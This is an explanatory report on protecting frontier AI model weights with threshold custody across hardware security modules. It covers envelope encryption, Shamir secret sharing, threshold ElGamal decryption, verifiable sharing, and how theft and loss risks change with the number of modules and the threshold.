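# Threshold custody of frontier model weights across hardware security modules: how security depends on the number of modules and on adaptive corruption

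## What would it mean to put a model's weights under threshold custody?

In threshold custody, the owner of a secret splits it into shares, stores each share in a separate tamper-resistant device, and sets how many devices must act together before anyone can use the secret. In a t-of-n scheme, any t of the n shares are enough, but fewer are not. A three-of-five scheme, for example, protects the secret from a thief who breaks into two devices and lets the owner use it even after losing two in a fire. Certificate authorities and cryptocurrency custodians protect signing keys this way, and SafetyPin, a 2020 research system, did the same for phone backups.

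AI developers need to keep the weights of their most capable models secret. Threshold custody is an awkward fit for weights because they are far larger than a cryptographic key, and a model in commercial service needs them outside secure storage nearly all the time.

### What there is to guard

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, singled them out for protection because they are the product of everything expensive about building a model: the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing, which by the estimates RAND cites cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those expenses. He needs hardware, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the model's architecture, which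 he may be able to infer from the weights.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). This example uses round numbers and doesn't describe a particular model, but its scale is right. RAND put frontier models in the terabytes, and the *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refers to "multi-terabyte" weights.

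Theft of weights is irreversible, unlike most break-ins. The developer cannot delete a copy on someone else's disk, and because the copy runs on the thief's own hardware, the developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply. Stolen credentials, by contrast, can be cancelled. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors got hold of an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model, and could use it to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that document, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had touched the weights. RAND counts at least one permanent leak, and perhaps two, of models near the frontier of their day by 2024, citing the leaks of a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. In a policy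 framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed classifying unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

None of this applies to a model whose developer has published the weights. Guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

### What a hardware security module does

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. A program sends the module a request, such as to decrypt a message or sign a document, along with proof of authorization. The module does the work internally and returns the result. A well-made module erases its keys if it detects tampering.

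An HSM provides less protection than its name suggests. It cannot determine why a request was made, so someone who has stolen an administrator's credentials can use it to decrypt data repeatedly without ever learning the key, which for many purposes is as good as having the key. Nor can it protect its output after releasing it. It also cannot hold or run a model, because manufacturers build HSMs for short keys and small computations, not for 2 TB of weights and the arithmetic of a neural network. To address this gap, RAND recommended in 2024 developing "HSM-like" devices with an interface specialised for machine learning.

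The casing is an obstacle with a price, too. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes the penetration of physical hardware security.

### The key in front of the weights

Since the weights do not fit in the modules, the usual arrangement puts a key in between. Engineers call it envelope encryption, and it works like this:

1. The owner generates a data key, a random string of 256 bits (32 bytes), and encrypts the 2 TB of weights with it.
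2. A module holds another key, the wrapping key, and uses it to encrypt the data key. The encrypted data key can then sit on an ordinary disk next to the encrypted weights.
3. When a server needs to load the model, it sends the encrypted data key to the module with its credentials. The module checks them, decrypts the data key and returns it over a protected channel.
4. The server decrypts the weights.

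Under threshold custody, n modules hold shares of the wrapping key, and the server needs responses from t of them to decrypt the data key, which a single module could otherwise do alone. With threshold decryption, each module applies its own share, so the wrapping key never exists in one place. However, the modules' responses combine to produce the data key, which is held whole in the server's memory every time the model loads.

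So threshold custody of the weights is, in practice, threshold custody of a 32-byte data key. The weights are about 60 billion times larger, and their size helps protect them. Over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second, 2 TB takes eighteen and a half days to copy out. The key would cross the same connection in a small fraction of a second, or could be carried out on a slip of paper. As long as the cipher holds, though, a thief needs both the key and the encrypted file.

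An attacker could steal the encrypted weights and the data key at different times. If someone copies the encrypted weights this year, the owner can re-encrypt its own copies with a new data key, but the old key still decrypts the stolen copy. The owner therefore has to destroy every copy of the old key or keep it secret for as long as the model is worth stealing.

### Stored, moving and in use

Weights exist in three states, and threshold custody does not treat them alike.

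Stored weights are those on disks and in backups. Here the method does exactly what it promises: without t modules, the files are noise.

Weights move between data centres, or from storage to the machines that run the model. They keep the same protection in transit as long as they stay encrypted and the data key does not travel with them. Under RAND's benchmark, plaintext weights should never cross public or unencrypted channels. But a machine decrypts the weights near the end of the journey.

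Threshold custody does not protect weights while the model is running, because the processors need the actual weights in memory to compute with them. Protection at that stage must come mainly from confidential computing, which runs the model inside hardware that isolates it from the machine's owner and operating system.

How much threshold custody protects a model's weights depends on how often they are in use. RAND assumes that frontier models need high availability online, and a model that serves the public around the clock always has decrypted copies on many machines. For such a model, the modules control who may start a new copy but have no control over the copies already running. Threshold custody is much better suited to weights that are rarely used, such as a backup or the weights of a model that its developer has retired or decided to hold back.

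Putting the official copy of the weights under threshold custody also does not protect a plaintext copy on a research server. RAND's second-level benchmark accounts for the possibility that researchers have copied weights to other servers, leaving untracked copies inside the network. It requires either a mechanism to prevent copies that break the security rules or regular searches for them.

### Who the attacker is

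RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software to armed break-ins. Four kinds of attacker account for most of the threats relevant to custody.

The thief is an outsider who wants to profit from the weights or use them, and who gets in with stolen credentials or through a software flaw. The insider already has authorized access. RAND's interviewees broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. According to the report, recruiting one is easier than people imagine because recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want. The state has money, patience and a stock of unpublished software flaws, and it may also have legal power over a developer on its territory. The supplier makes or maintains something the developer relies on. RAND's example is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought, and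 through which they read the classified traffic of dozens of countries for decades. If a developer buys five modules from one manufacturer, all five depend on the same supplier.

Cryptographers classify these attackers by what they learn and when. *Corruption* means gaining a module's secrets by any means, so a bribe counts the same as a laboratory attack on the chip. A *static adversary* must choose which modules to corrupt before the system starts. An *adaptive adversary* chooses each module to corrupt based on everything it has seen so far. A *mobile adversary* moves between modules over time and may eventually have corrupted each of them.

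Real intruders seem more adaptive than static. Someone who breaks into one module and finds a list of the others will presumably use it to choose the next target. None of these definitions covers an attacker who corrupts no module but sends a request that looks legitimate, in which case t honest modules will unlock the data key for him. A proof that a scheme survives t − 1 corruptions does not rule out this attack, so the rules about who may make requests and who must approve them matter as much as the cryptography.

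### What developers have said in public

RAND's report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a system at each level should be able to stop, and gives a benchmark set of security measures for each level. The table shows the measures most relevant to custody.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that bear on custody |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption of at least 128 bits, on a best-effort basis |
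| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | 256-bit encryption in storage; every key in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Multiparty authorization; interfaces that resist copying; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output rate; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated network for stored weights; no alternative route for recovering keys; eight layers |

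The listed measures don't include a threshold scheme, but one would fit at SL3 and SL5. Multiparty authorization at SL3 has the same purpose of preventing any one person from accessing the weights. SL5 forbids recovery routes, so a key held in a single module is lost if that module fails, whereas a 3-of-5 key would survive the loss of any two modules without a recovery route. It is less clear whether three modules would count as three of RAND's "independent" layers, because that depends on what the modules have in common.

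The levels are based on expert judgement from more than thirty interviews, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. At the extremes of opinion on SL4 and SL5, some thought SL3 measures already suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The developer statements from 2025 and 2026 considered here all come from Anthropic, so they are evidence about one company. When Anthropic introduced its stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to weights and preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth. As the 2 TB example suggests, the weights are so large that bandwidth limits make transferring them slow, which gives defenders time to notice and block the transfer.

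The *Risk Report* of February 2026 lists ten controls. One is "multi-party access controls", under which a second employee must approve a request to access the weights. Others restrict which software may run on employees' devices, which devices can log in to systems that hold weights, and where in the cloud anyone can write the weights. The list includes neither encryption of the weights nor division of keys among modules. The weights may still be encrypted, because the list covers only "notable" controls and Anthropic redacted part of the entry on multi-party access for public safety.

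The entry's abbreviation for the control, "2PC", could also mislead. In cryptography it usually stands for two-party computation, a technique in which two machines compute on secrets that neither reveals to the other, but Anthropic is describing an approval rule. Under an ordinary approval rule, a system checks that two people have approved and then grants access by itself, so an attacker who controls that system needs neither person. A 2-of-2 threshold scheme can look identical to the employees who use it, but it has no such system, because no single component has enough information to grant access.

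In its February report, Anthropic does not claim to stop state programmes that specifically target the company or "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report kept these exclusions, and Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar of stopping these attackers. Threshold custody would only partly help with the insiders. It could stop one of them from unlocking a stored copy alone, but not from reaching weights that the data key has already decrypted on the machines that process them.

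Anthropic's plans mostly concern that far side. In the October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, the company reported a prototype of its key workflows under "extreme security practices", said it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future, and added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security. Five months earlier it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The public roadmap is redacted.

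As of December 2026, no AI developer is known to have published a threshold scheme for its model weights. The public material on applying threshold schemes to weights comes from companies that sell key-management products. A developer could be using such a scheme privately and would have reasons to keep it quiet, but outsiders have no design or performance record to examine. Such a scheme is also not an obvious priority for the field. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society where progress mattered most. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof module for the weights came eighth, but splitting keys among several modules did not appear as a separate item in the top ten.

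## How can several modules unlock a secret that none of them holds?

Threshold custody depends on two pieces of mathematics: secret sharing, which splits a key, and threshold decryption, which uses the key without reassembling it.

Secret sharing came first. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, began with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their papers so that any six can open the cabinet but no five can. Ordinary locks are impractical for this because every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist carries 252 keys. Shamir wanted a better method for protecting cryptographic keys, where "further encryptions change the problem rather than solve it". In envelope encryption, for example, somebody still has to protect the wrapping key. Keeping one copy in a safe risks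 losing it in a fire, and keeping copies in five safes gives a thief five chances to steal it.

### Splitting a number

Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree at most t − 1. Shamir's scheme puts the secret where the curve crosses the vertical axis and gives each module one other point on the curve. To share a secret s, the owner picks t − 1 random coefficients and forms

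f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

Module 1 receives f(1), module 2 receives f(2), and so on up to f(n). All arithmetic is modulo p (only the remainder after division by p is kept), where p is a prime larger than both the secret and n.

Suppose a 3-of-5 scheme uses the small prime p = 17. If the secret is 11 and the random coefficients are 3 and 5, the polynomial is f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x².

| Module | f(x) | Share (remainder modulo 17) |
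|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 | 37 | 3 |
| 3 | 65 | 14 |
| 4 | 103 | 1 |
| 5 | 151 | 15 |

Any three shares give the secret back through Lagrange interpolation, a formula for reading off a polynomial's value from enough of its points. Each share gets a weight, and the weighted shares add up to f(0). The weight for module i is the product of j/(j − i) over the other modules j taking part. For modules 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1, so the secret is

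3·2 − 3·3 + 14 = 11

Modules 2, 4 and 5 can also recover the secret. Their weights are 9, 12 and 14, since dividing by 3 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 6. The sum is 9·3 + 12·1 + 14·15 = 249, which leaves remainder 11 when divided by 17. The weights depend only on which modules take part, not on what they hold, so anyone can compute them, and threshold decryption relies on this.

Shamir recommended setting n = 2t − 1, which 3-of-5 satisfies, so that a scheme tolerates as many lost shares as stolen ones.

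### Why two shares reveal nothing

Suppose the thief has the shares of modules 1 and 2. By the recovery formula, the secret is 3·2 − 3·3 plus the third module's share, or the third share minus 3. He knows nothing about the third share, so this doesn't help him. If it is 14, the secret is 11. If it is 3, the secret is 0, which is also possible because the curve 11x + 8x² passes through both of his points. Each of the 17 possible secrets has exactly one such curve.

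He also has no reason to prefer one curve to another, because the owner drew the two random coefficients from 17 × 17 = 289 equally likely pairs, and exactly one pair fits each candidate secret. The thief should therefore give each candidate the same odds after the theft as before it. Cryptographers call this perfect secrecy. It doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve, so a faster computer wouldn't help him.

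The secrecy depends on the coefficients being random. If the thief can predict them, he needs only one share to recover the secret. Zero must also be a possible value. The curve for candidate 1 is the straight line 1 + x, so if the owner allowed only true parabolas, this thief could rule out 1. With a prime large enough for a 256-bit key, that leak would be negligible, but a faulty random number generator could cause a much worse one.

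Each share is as long as the secret, which is fine for a 32-byte key but would be a burden for 2 TB of weights.

### Using the key without rebuilding it

Shamir imagined a company that signs its cheques with a machine. Three executives insert their cards, and the machine rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys its temporary copy of the key. Between cheques the machine contains no secret, so Shamir saw no need to protect it against inspection. But while signing, it holds the whole key, and someone who had tampered with it could keep a copy and sign without the cards from then on. In *Threshold cryptosystems* (1990), Desmedt and Frankel rejected rebuilding the key for this reason. They added that the damage is worse for public-key systems because a public key is harder to replace.

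They sent the ciphertext to the modules that hold the shares instead. Their scheme uses ElGamal, a public-key encryption system, so the wrapping key now has two parts: a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a private key, of which each module holds a share.

ElGamal encryption uses powers of a fixed number g, in a setting where raising g to a power is easy but recovering the exponent from the result (the discrete logarithm problem) is believed to be infeasible. The private key is a number x and the public key is h = g^x. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random r and sends u = g^r and v = m·h^r. The factor h^r hides the message, but it equals u^x, so anyone who has x can compute it and divide v by it to recover m.

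The threshold version, as Das, Ren and Yang set it out in *Adaptively Secure Threshold ElGamal Decryption from DDH*, has the modules compute u^x jointly. For a server asking several HSMs to decrypt, it works like this:

1. Module i holds xᵢ, its Shamir share of the private key x.
2. The server sends u to t modules, along with its credentials.
3. Each module checks the credentials, raises u to the power xᵢ and returns the result. The share stays inside the module.
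4. The server raises each response to that module's Lagrange weight and multiplies the results together. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product is u raised to the weighted sum of the shares, which is u^x.
5. The server divides v by u^x and has the message m.

Step 4 is Shamir's recovery formula carried out in the exponent, where nobody can read the answer. (Das and colleagues use t for the number of corrupt modules that a scheme tolerates, so a 3-of-5 scheme has t = 2 in their notation.)

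As an example, the five shares above can be shares of the private key 11, with encryption modulo 103 and g = 8. The powers of 8 repeat every 17 steps modulo 103, so the exponents follow the same modulo-17 arithmetic as before. The public key is 8¹¹ = 23. A sender encrypts the message 34 with r = 3, which gives u = 8³ = 100 and v = 34·23³ = 30. Modules 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 2, 3 and 14, so they return 100² = 9, 100³ = 76 and 100¹⁴ = 61. Raising these to the weights 3, −3 and 1 gives 8, 72 and 61, whose product is 13. Dividing 30 by 13 modulo 103 recovers the message, 34, without anyone computing the private key.

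The scheme gives up perfect secrecy. The public key g^x determines x, so a thief with unlimited computing power could find x without stealing any shares. Security therefore depends on a hardness assumption and on what else the thief can do. Das and colleagues note that plain threshold ElGamal is secure only against an attacker who cannot get ciphertexts of his own choosing decrypted. That is a strong assumption for modules whose job is to decrypt on request. A stronger variant attaches a proof to each ciphertext, which the modules check before they respond. It is a separate question whether the security proofs hold against an attacker who chooses which modules to corrupt during the attack.

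Quantum computers are a longer-term worry because a large enough one would solve the discrete logarithm problem. A thief who has copied both the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key can keep them and wait for such a machine. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), from the US standards institute, lists elliptic-curve keys, which most modern ElGamal systems use, as quantum-vulnerable. It invites threshold versions of newer standards, including the decryption step inside ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method of public-key encryption. This work is at an early stage. NIST scheduled 24 preview talks for September and October 2026, with full submissions to follow.

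### What the modules hand over

In envelope encryption, the message m is the data key, so the server ends up with the whole data key but never obtains the wrapping key.

A hardware prototype shows the same division. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, a security module built from 120 tamper-resistant smart-card chips in 40 groups of three, with the chips in each group coming from different manufacturers. Myst uses a simpler kind of sharing than Shamir's, in which the shares add up to the key and all three chips must respond. The reported computational overhead for decryption was below 1%. Neither the private key nor its shares leave an honest chip, but the host computer that requested the decryption receives the plaintext.

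The chips encrypt their responses so that only the host can read them. Otherwise, anyone who intercepted the responses and had the ciphertext could do the last two steps. This encryption doesn't protect against malware on an authorised host, which, as Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge, can use the key but not extract it.

This protects a signing key well. The malware gets one signature per request, and it gets no more once the owner cuts off its access. With a data key, a single response gives the malware the key itself, and cutting off access afterwards doesn't take it back. The mathematics is equally sound in both cases, but it protects less when the output is another key.

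The modules could also keep the data key in shares, since Brandão and Peralta allow a threshold scheme to leave its output split among the parties. But the modules would then have to decrypt the weights jointly. AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, works on blocks of 16 bytes, so 2 TB is 125 billion blocks. For threshold versions of such ciphers, Brandão and Peralta ask teams to measure a single block and suggest that they might also try many, such as 256. Even if joint decryption were fast enough, the machine running the model would still need the decrypted weights.

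### Who makes the shares

The simplest method uses a trusted dealer, a machine that generates the private key, splits it into shares and sends them to the modules. The dealer holds the whole key, so it must then erase it. Desmedt and Frankel remark that once the shares are out, "the center can blow itself up". If the dealer kept a copy, the modules would still work normally and the owner would have no sign that the copy existed.

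Distributed key generation removes the dealer. *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party* (Pedersen, 1991) proposes a protocol in which every module acts as the dealer for a random number of its own. Each module splits its number with a fresh polynomial, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other modules. It then adds the piece it kept to the pieces it received. The sum of several polynomials is another polynomial, so these totals are Shamir shares of the sum of all the random numbers. That sum is the private key, though nobody has computed it. If five modules pick 4, 9, 16, 2 and 14, the sum is 45, and the private key is again 11 (45 modulo 17).

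Each module must also publish g raised to its random number, because multiplying these values gives the public key. A corrupt module could wait until the others had published their values, then choose its own so that the product was a public key whose private key it already held. To prevent this, each module first publishes a commitment, a sealed version of its value that it cannot change later, and the modules reveal their values only after all the commitments have been published. Myst uses the same order, with a hash as the commitment.

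Pedersen assumes an honest majority, specifically that n is at least 2t − 1. A 3-of-5 scheme just meets this condition, but a 4-of-5 scheme doesn't.

Distributed key generation creates the wrapping key but not the data key, so it solves only part of the problem for model weights. A machine still has to generate the data key and encrypt the weights with it, and while doing so it holds both the key and the plaintext weights. It can wrap the data key with the public key, without contacting any module. The data key therefore exists whole in at least two places, on the machine that first encrypts the weights and on any machine that later decrypts them. Pedersen similarly conceded that his protocol still needed a trusted party for decryption.

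### Catching a wrong share

Suppose the dealer in the 3-of-5 example gives module 3 the share 15 instead of 14. Modules 1, 2 and 3 will recover the secret 12, while modules 2, 4 and 5 will recover 11. Shamir's scheme has no built-in check to show that either answer is wrong. The owner of a backup might discover the error only years later, when the weights decrypt to noise.

A faulty dealer can give honest participants shares that produce different secrets depending on who takes part. Verifiable secret sharing addresses this by letting each recipient test its share on arrival. Earlier versions required an exchange of messages to prove that a share was valid. *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Feldman, 1987) removes that exchange, so only the dealer sends messages and each recipient checks its share alone.

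In the usual form of the check, the dealer publishes g raised to the secret and to each of the other coefficients. With g = 8 and the polynomial 11 + 3x + 5x², the published values are 8¹¹ = 23, 8³ = 100 and 8⁵ = 14. Module 2 received the share 3, so it computes 8³ = 100. It then uses only the published values to evaluate the polynomial at x = 2 in the exponent: 23 · 100² · 14⁴ = 100. The results match, so it accepts the share. If the dealer had sent 4, the module would have computed 8⁴ = 79 and rejected it. Pedersen's modules run this check on every piece they receive during key generation. The senders sign their pieces, so a module that receives a bad one can publish it as evidence.

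*Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* describes Feldman's method as still popular and proves a variant secure even when most of the participants are corrupt. In that setting, however, a corrupt recipient may be able to stop an honest dealer from completing the sharing.

When the secret is an ElGamal private key, publishing g raised to the secret reveals nothing new, because that value is the public key. Publishing it would weaken protection if an owner skipped the wrapping key and shared the data key directly. Shamir's scheme alone would hide the data key perfectly, but with the published value, only the discrete logarithm problem would protect it. Brandão and Peralta give the example of an elliptic-curve commitment to an AES-256 key, which would make the whole scheme quantum-vulnerable even though AES-256 is considered quantum-resistant.

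A module with a good share can still return a bad response, because it is faulty or someone has corrupted it. In *Adaptively Secure Non-Interactive Threshold Cryptosystems*, Libert and Yung define threshold decryption so that each module has a public verification key, which the combiner uses to check the module's responses before using them. In threshold ElGamal, the verification key is g raised to the module's share, and the module attaches a proof that it used the same exponent on u. The proof reveals nothing else about the share. The modules don't need to communicate with each other, which is convenient if they are in different buildings.

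Without such a test, the server would have to guess which responses to combine. If two of five modules return false results, only one of the ten possible sets of three excludes both, and Feldman points out that the odds of guessing correctly shrink exponentially as the numbers grow. With the test, the server discards the two bad responses, decrypts with the other three and identifies the modules that need replacing. In a 4-of-5 scheme, the same two modules would block decryption, although they would hold only two of the four shares needed to recover the secret.

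## Does adding modules make the secret safer?

Adding modules makes a secret safer only if the threshold, the number of modules an attacker must break, rises too. If the threshold stays the same, each new module gives the attacker another target. The effect is easy to calculate if the modules fail independently, meaning that breaking one makes it neither easier nor harder to break the next. This assumption is generous because real modules may share a manufacturer, software or administrators. A later section tests it.

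### The chance of losing t modules to an attacker

Suppose an attacker has probability p of corrupting each of n modules during the time the secret is worth stealing. In a t-of-n scheme he gets the secret if he corrupts at least t of them. The chance of that is a binomial sum:

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from t to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i modules out of n. Each term is the chance that he corrupts exactly i modules and fails with the rest.

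If p = 5%, an illustrative figure and not an estimate for any real device, a key in a single module has a 5% chance of theft. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the chance that an attacker takes exactly three modules is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. The chance of taking exactly four is 0.003%, and taking all five is rarer still. The total chance of theft is 0.12%, about 1 in 860.

Putting a full copy of the key in each of the five modules creates a 1-of-5 scheme, which is less safe than keeping a single copy in one module. The attacker fails only if all five modules hold out, which has probability 0.95⁵, so he succeeds 22.6% of the time, compared with 5% for one module.

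There are good reasons to make copies anyway. *Google Cloud Key Vault Service* (Walfish, 2018) describes a system that protects the keys to Android phone backups with the phone's PIN. Google groups its security chips into cohorts, and every chip in a cohort holds the same private key. The chips sit in separate data centres, so users don't lose their data because of a burned-out chip or a maintenance shutdown. But a thief who extracted the key from any one chip, and also had the stored backup keys, could start guessing the PINs of everyone assigned to that cohort. Google divided users among many cohorts to increase capacity, which also limits the damage from one compromised chip.

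Adding modules makes the key less safe if the threshold stays the same. Going from 3-of-5 to 3-of-10 raises the attacker's chance from 0.12% to 1.15%, because the number of different sets of three modules rises from 10 to 120. With 17 modules and a threshold of three, the attacker's chance is 5.03%, slightly higher than with a single module. With 50 modules, it is 46%. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019) warn in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report for NIST, that a scheme with a low threshold can be easier to attack than one ordinary device, even when each component requires a different attack.

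### Raising the threshold in proportion

Doubling both numbers, from 3-of-5 to 6-of-10, cuts the attacker's chance from 0.12% to about 0.0003%, or 1 in 360,000. Whether doubling helps depends on how vulnerable each module is. All three schemes in this table require 60% of the modules:

| Risk per module | 3-of-5 | 6-of-10 | 12-of-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12% | 0.0003% | 0.000000002% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
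| 50% | 50.0% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 85.0% | 88.7% |

As the number of modules n grows, the fraction that the attacker corrupts tends to get closer to p. If p is below t/n, he succeeds only by corrupting an unusually large fraction, which becomes less likely as n grows. By Hoeffding's inequality, his chance of success is no more than exp(−2n(t/n − p)²), which shrinks exponentially in n. If p is above t/n, corrupting a typical fraction is enough, so adding modules eventually makes his success nearly certain.

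Adding modules weakens secrecy if each one holds a full copy of the secret. It also weakens secrecy if the modules hold shares and the threshold t stays fixed, though secrecy starts out stronger because an attacker must compromise t modules rather than one. Raising t in proportion to the number of modules n strengthens secrecy, provided each module's probability of compromise is below t/n.

That last condition describes what happens as a scheme grows, and a small scheme that meets it can still be less safe than a single module. In a 2-of-5 scheme whose modules each have a 20% risk, well below t/n = 40%, the attacker's chance of success is 26%, compared with 20% for a single module. The chance falls to 12% at 4-of-10 and 3% at 8-of-20.

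A well-chosen threshold can also make up for weaker modules. A 3-of-5 scheme is as safe as a single module with a 5% risk, even if each of its own modules has a risk of about 19%. Brandão and colleagues note that a threshold scheme may be the more secure choice even when its components are individually easier to compromise, for instance if they are also easier to patch.

The risk to the secret grows over time. Suppose the 5% is a yearly risk, and a corrupted module stays corrupted without anyone noticing. After ten years, there is a 40% chance that the attacker has corrupted any given module. His chance of holding at least three of five is then 32%, up from 0.12% after the first year, and his chance of holding at least six of ten is 17%. In the fourteenth year the cumulative risk per module passes 50%, and from then on the 3-of-5 scheme is worse than a single module. This matters for a data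 key, which may have to stay secret for years. Replacing corrupted modules or renewing their shares can keep the attacker from accumulating enough of them, and Brandão and colleagues note that a threshold scheme without such measures may be less reliable than a conventional one.

### What "security grows" can mean

The claim that a system's security grows with the number of modules may mean that an attacker must compromise more modules, that an attack is less likely to succeed, or that the mathematical proof gives a stronger guarantee. Later sections show that adding modules can increase security in one of these senses while reducing it in another.

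The number of modules an attacker must take is t, whatever n is. Going from 3-of-5 to 3-of-10 leaves this number at three, even though the attacker's chance of success rises tenfold. The count also hides differences between modules. If some are in worse-guarded buildings than others, an attacker who needs three can pick the three easiest, and he has more to choose from with ten modules than with five. The advantage of the count is that it doesn't require estimating a probability. SafetyPin uses a measure of this kind, and is designed so that the number of modules an attacker must take grows with the size of the whole fleet.

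Counting modules treats each one as either intact or broken, but some attacks reveal only part of a module's secret. An attacker who measures a chip's power consumption or timing may learn a little about every share without fully learning any. Brandão and colleagues report that the difficulty of such an attack grows exponentially with the number of shares if all n shares are needed, the implementation is suitable, and the measurements are noisy enough to meet reasonable assumptions. By contrast, encrypting with n different keys in succession on one chip may slow an attack based on power consumption only by a factor of about n.

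Owners most want to know the attacker's chance of success, but it is the hardest thing to establish. It depends on p, the risk that a given module is compromised. That risk depends on who the attacker is, how well the owner guards the modules and how long the secret must last, and no theorem gives its value. The same 3-of-5 scheme is excellent when p is 5% and nearly useless when p is 70%.

The strength of the proof concerns how well the scheme resists an attacker who has fewer than t modules. With Shamir's scheme alone, he learns nothing about the secret. With threshold decryption, a proof typically shows that if he could win a formally defined attack game, someone could use his method to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof limits his advantage, which is how much better than chance he does in the game. This limit is usually the chance of solving the hard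 problem multiplied by a factor called the security loss. A loss of 20 bits makes the guarantee about a million times weaker than the assumption it rests on.

In some proofs, the security loss grows with the number of modules. An owner who moves from 3-of-5 to 6-of-10 could then be less likely to lose six modules to a thief than they were to lose three, but have a weaker proof that the secret stays safe if the thief takes only five. The scheme may still be just as hard to break as before, because the loss may come from the method of proof.

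The two kinds of calculation also cover different failures. The binomial sum assumes that fewer than t shares are worthless, while a proof assumes that the attacker has fewer than t. Brandão and colleagues make a similar distinction, calling proofs essential for identifying the assumptions behind a scheme but asking separately how hard it would be in practice to compromise more components than the scheme tolerates.

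### The price in lost keys

Modules can also fail by breaking, burning or going missing. The owner of a t-of-n scheme loses the secret when fewer than t working shares remain, which happens once n − t + 1 modules have failed. If failures are independent, the same binomial sum gives the probability of losing the secret, with n − t + 1 replacing t and the failure risk replacing the corruption risk. The next table assumes that each module has a 5% risk of corruption and a 5% risk of failure.

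| Scheme | Chance of theft | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| One module | 5% | 5% |
| 1-of-5 (full copies) | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |
| 3-of-10 | 1.15% | 0.0000002% |
| 6-of-10 | 0.0003% | 0.006% |

Full copies and 5-of-5 each nearly eliminate one danger but make the other more than four times as likely as with a single module. For a fixed number of modules, any change to the threshold reduces one danger and increases the other. Brandão and colleagues therefore recommend stating a separate threshold for each security property. A 3-of-3 scheme, for example, tolerates two leaked shares but no lost ones. They add that the property with the lower threshold isn't necessarily the easier one to attack. An attacker might be able to learn the secret by measuring the devices from outside, but might have to break into one and change its contents to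 disrupt the output.

Adding modules and raising the threshold in proportion makes both theft and loss less likely, as long as each module's risk of corruption is below t/n and its risk of failure is below 1 − t/n. Compared with a 3-of-5 scheme, a 6-of-10 scheme has a chance of theft about 420 times lower and a chance of loss about 18 times lower. A threshold near half, as in Shamir's rule of n = 2t − 1, leaves a margin against both risks. However, 6-of-10 requires twice as many devices to buy and guard, and six of them must answer whenever a server needs the key.

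The loss figures depend on the modules being independent as much as the theft figures do. In the Google system, installing new firmware on a chip wipes its stored keys, a precaution against malicious updates. Walfish described updating as functionally equivalent to destroying and replacing the hardware. If a bug forced Google to update every chip in a cohort, extra copies would not help, and Google would have to move users gradually to new keys.

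### An election that nobody could count

In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) lost the result of its own election this way. It had used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots, and had divided the decryption key among the three members of its election committee. All three had to contribute to decryption, so that no two could collude to learn the outcome or read individual votes (IACR, 2025). One member irretrievably lost his private key, in what the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The election's public page showed that the other two had submitted their parts, but nobody could decrypt the result without the third.

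The cryptography worked as designed, but the rule that prevented two trustees from secretly reading the ballots also prevented two trustees from counting them. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* identifies the trustee who lost the key as Moti Yung, who wrote one of the standard treatments of threshold decryption with Libert, so inexperience was not to blame. *WTF*, from the German technology site heise online, remarked that the professional cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

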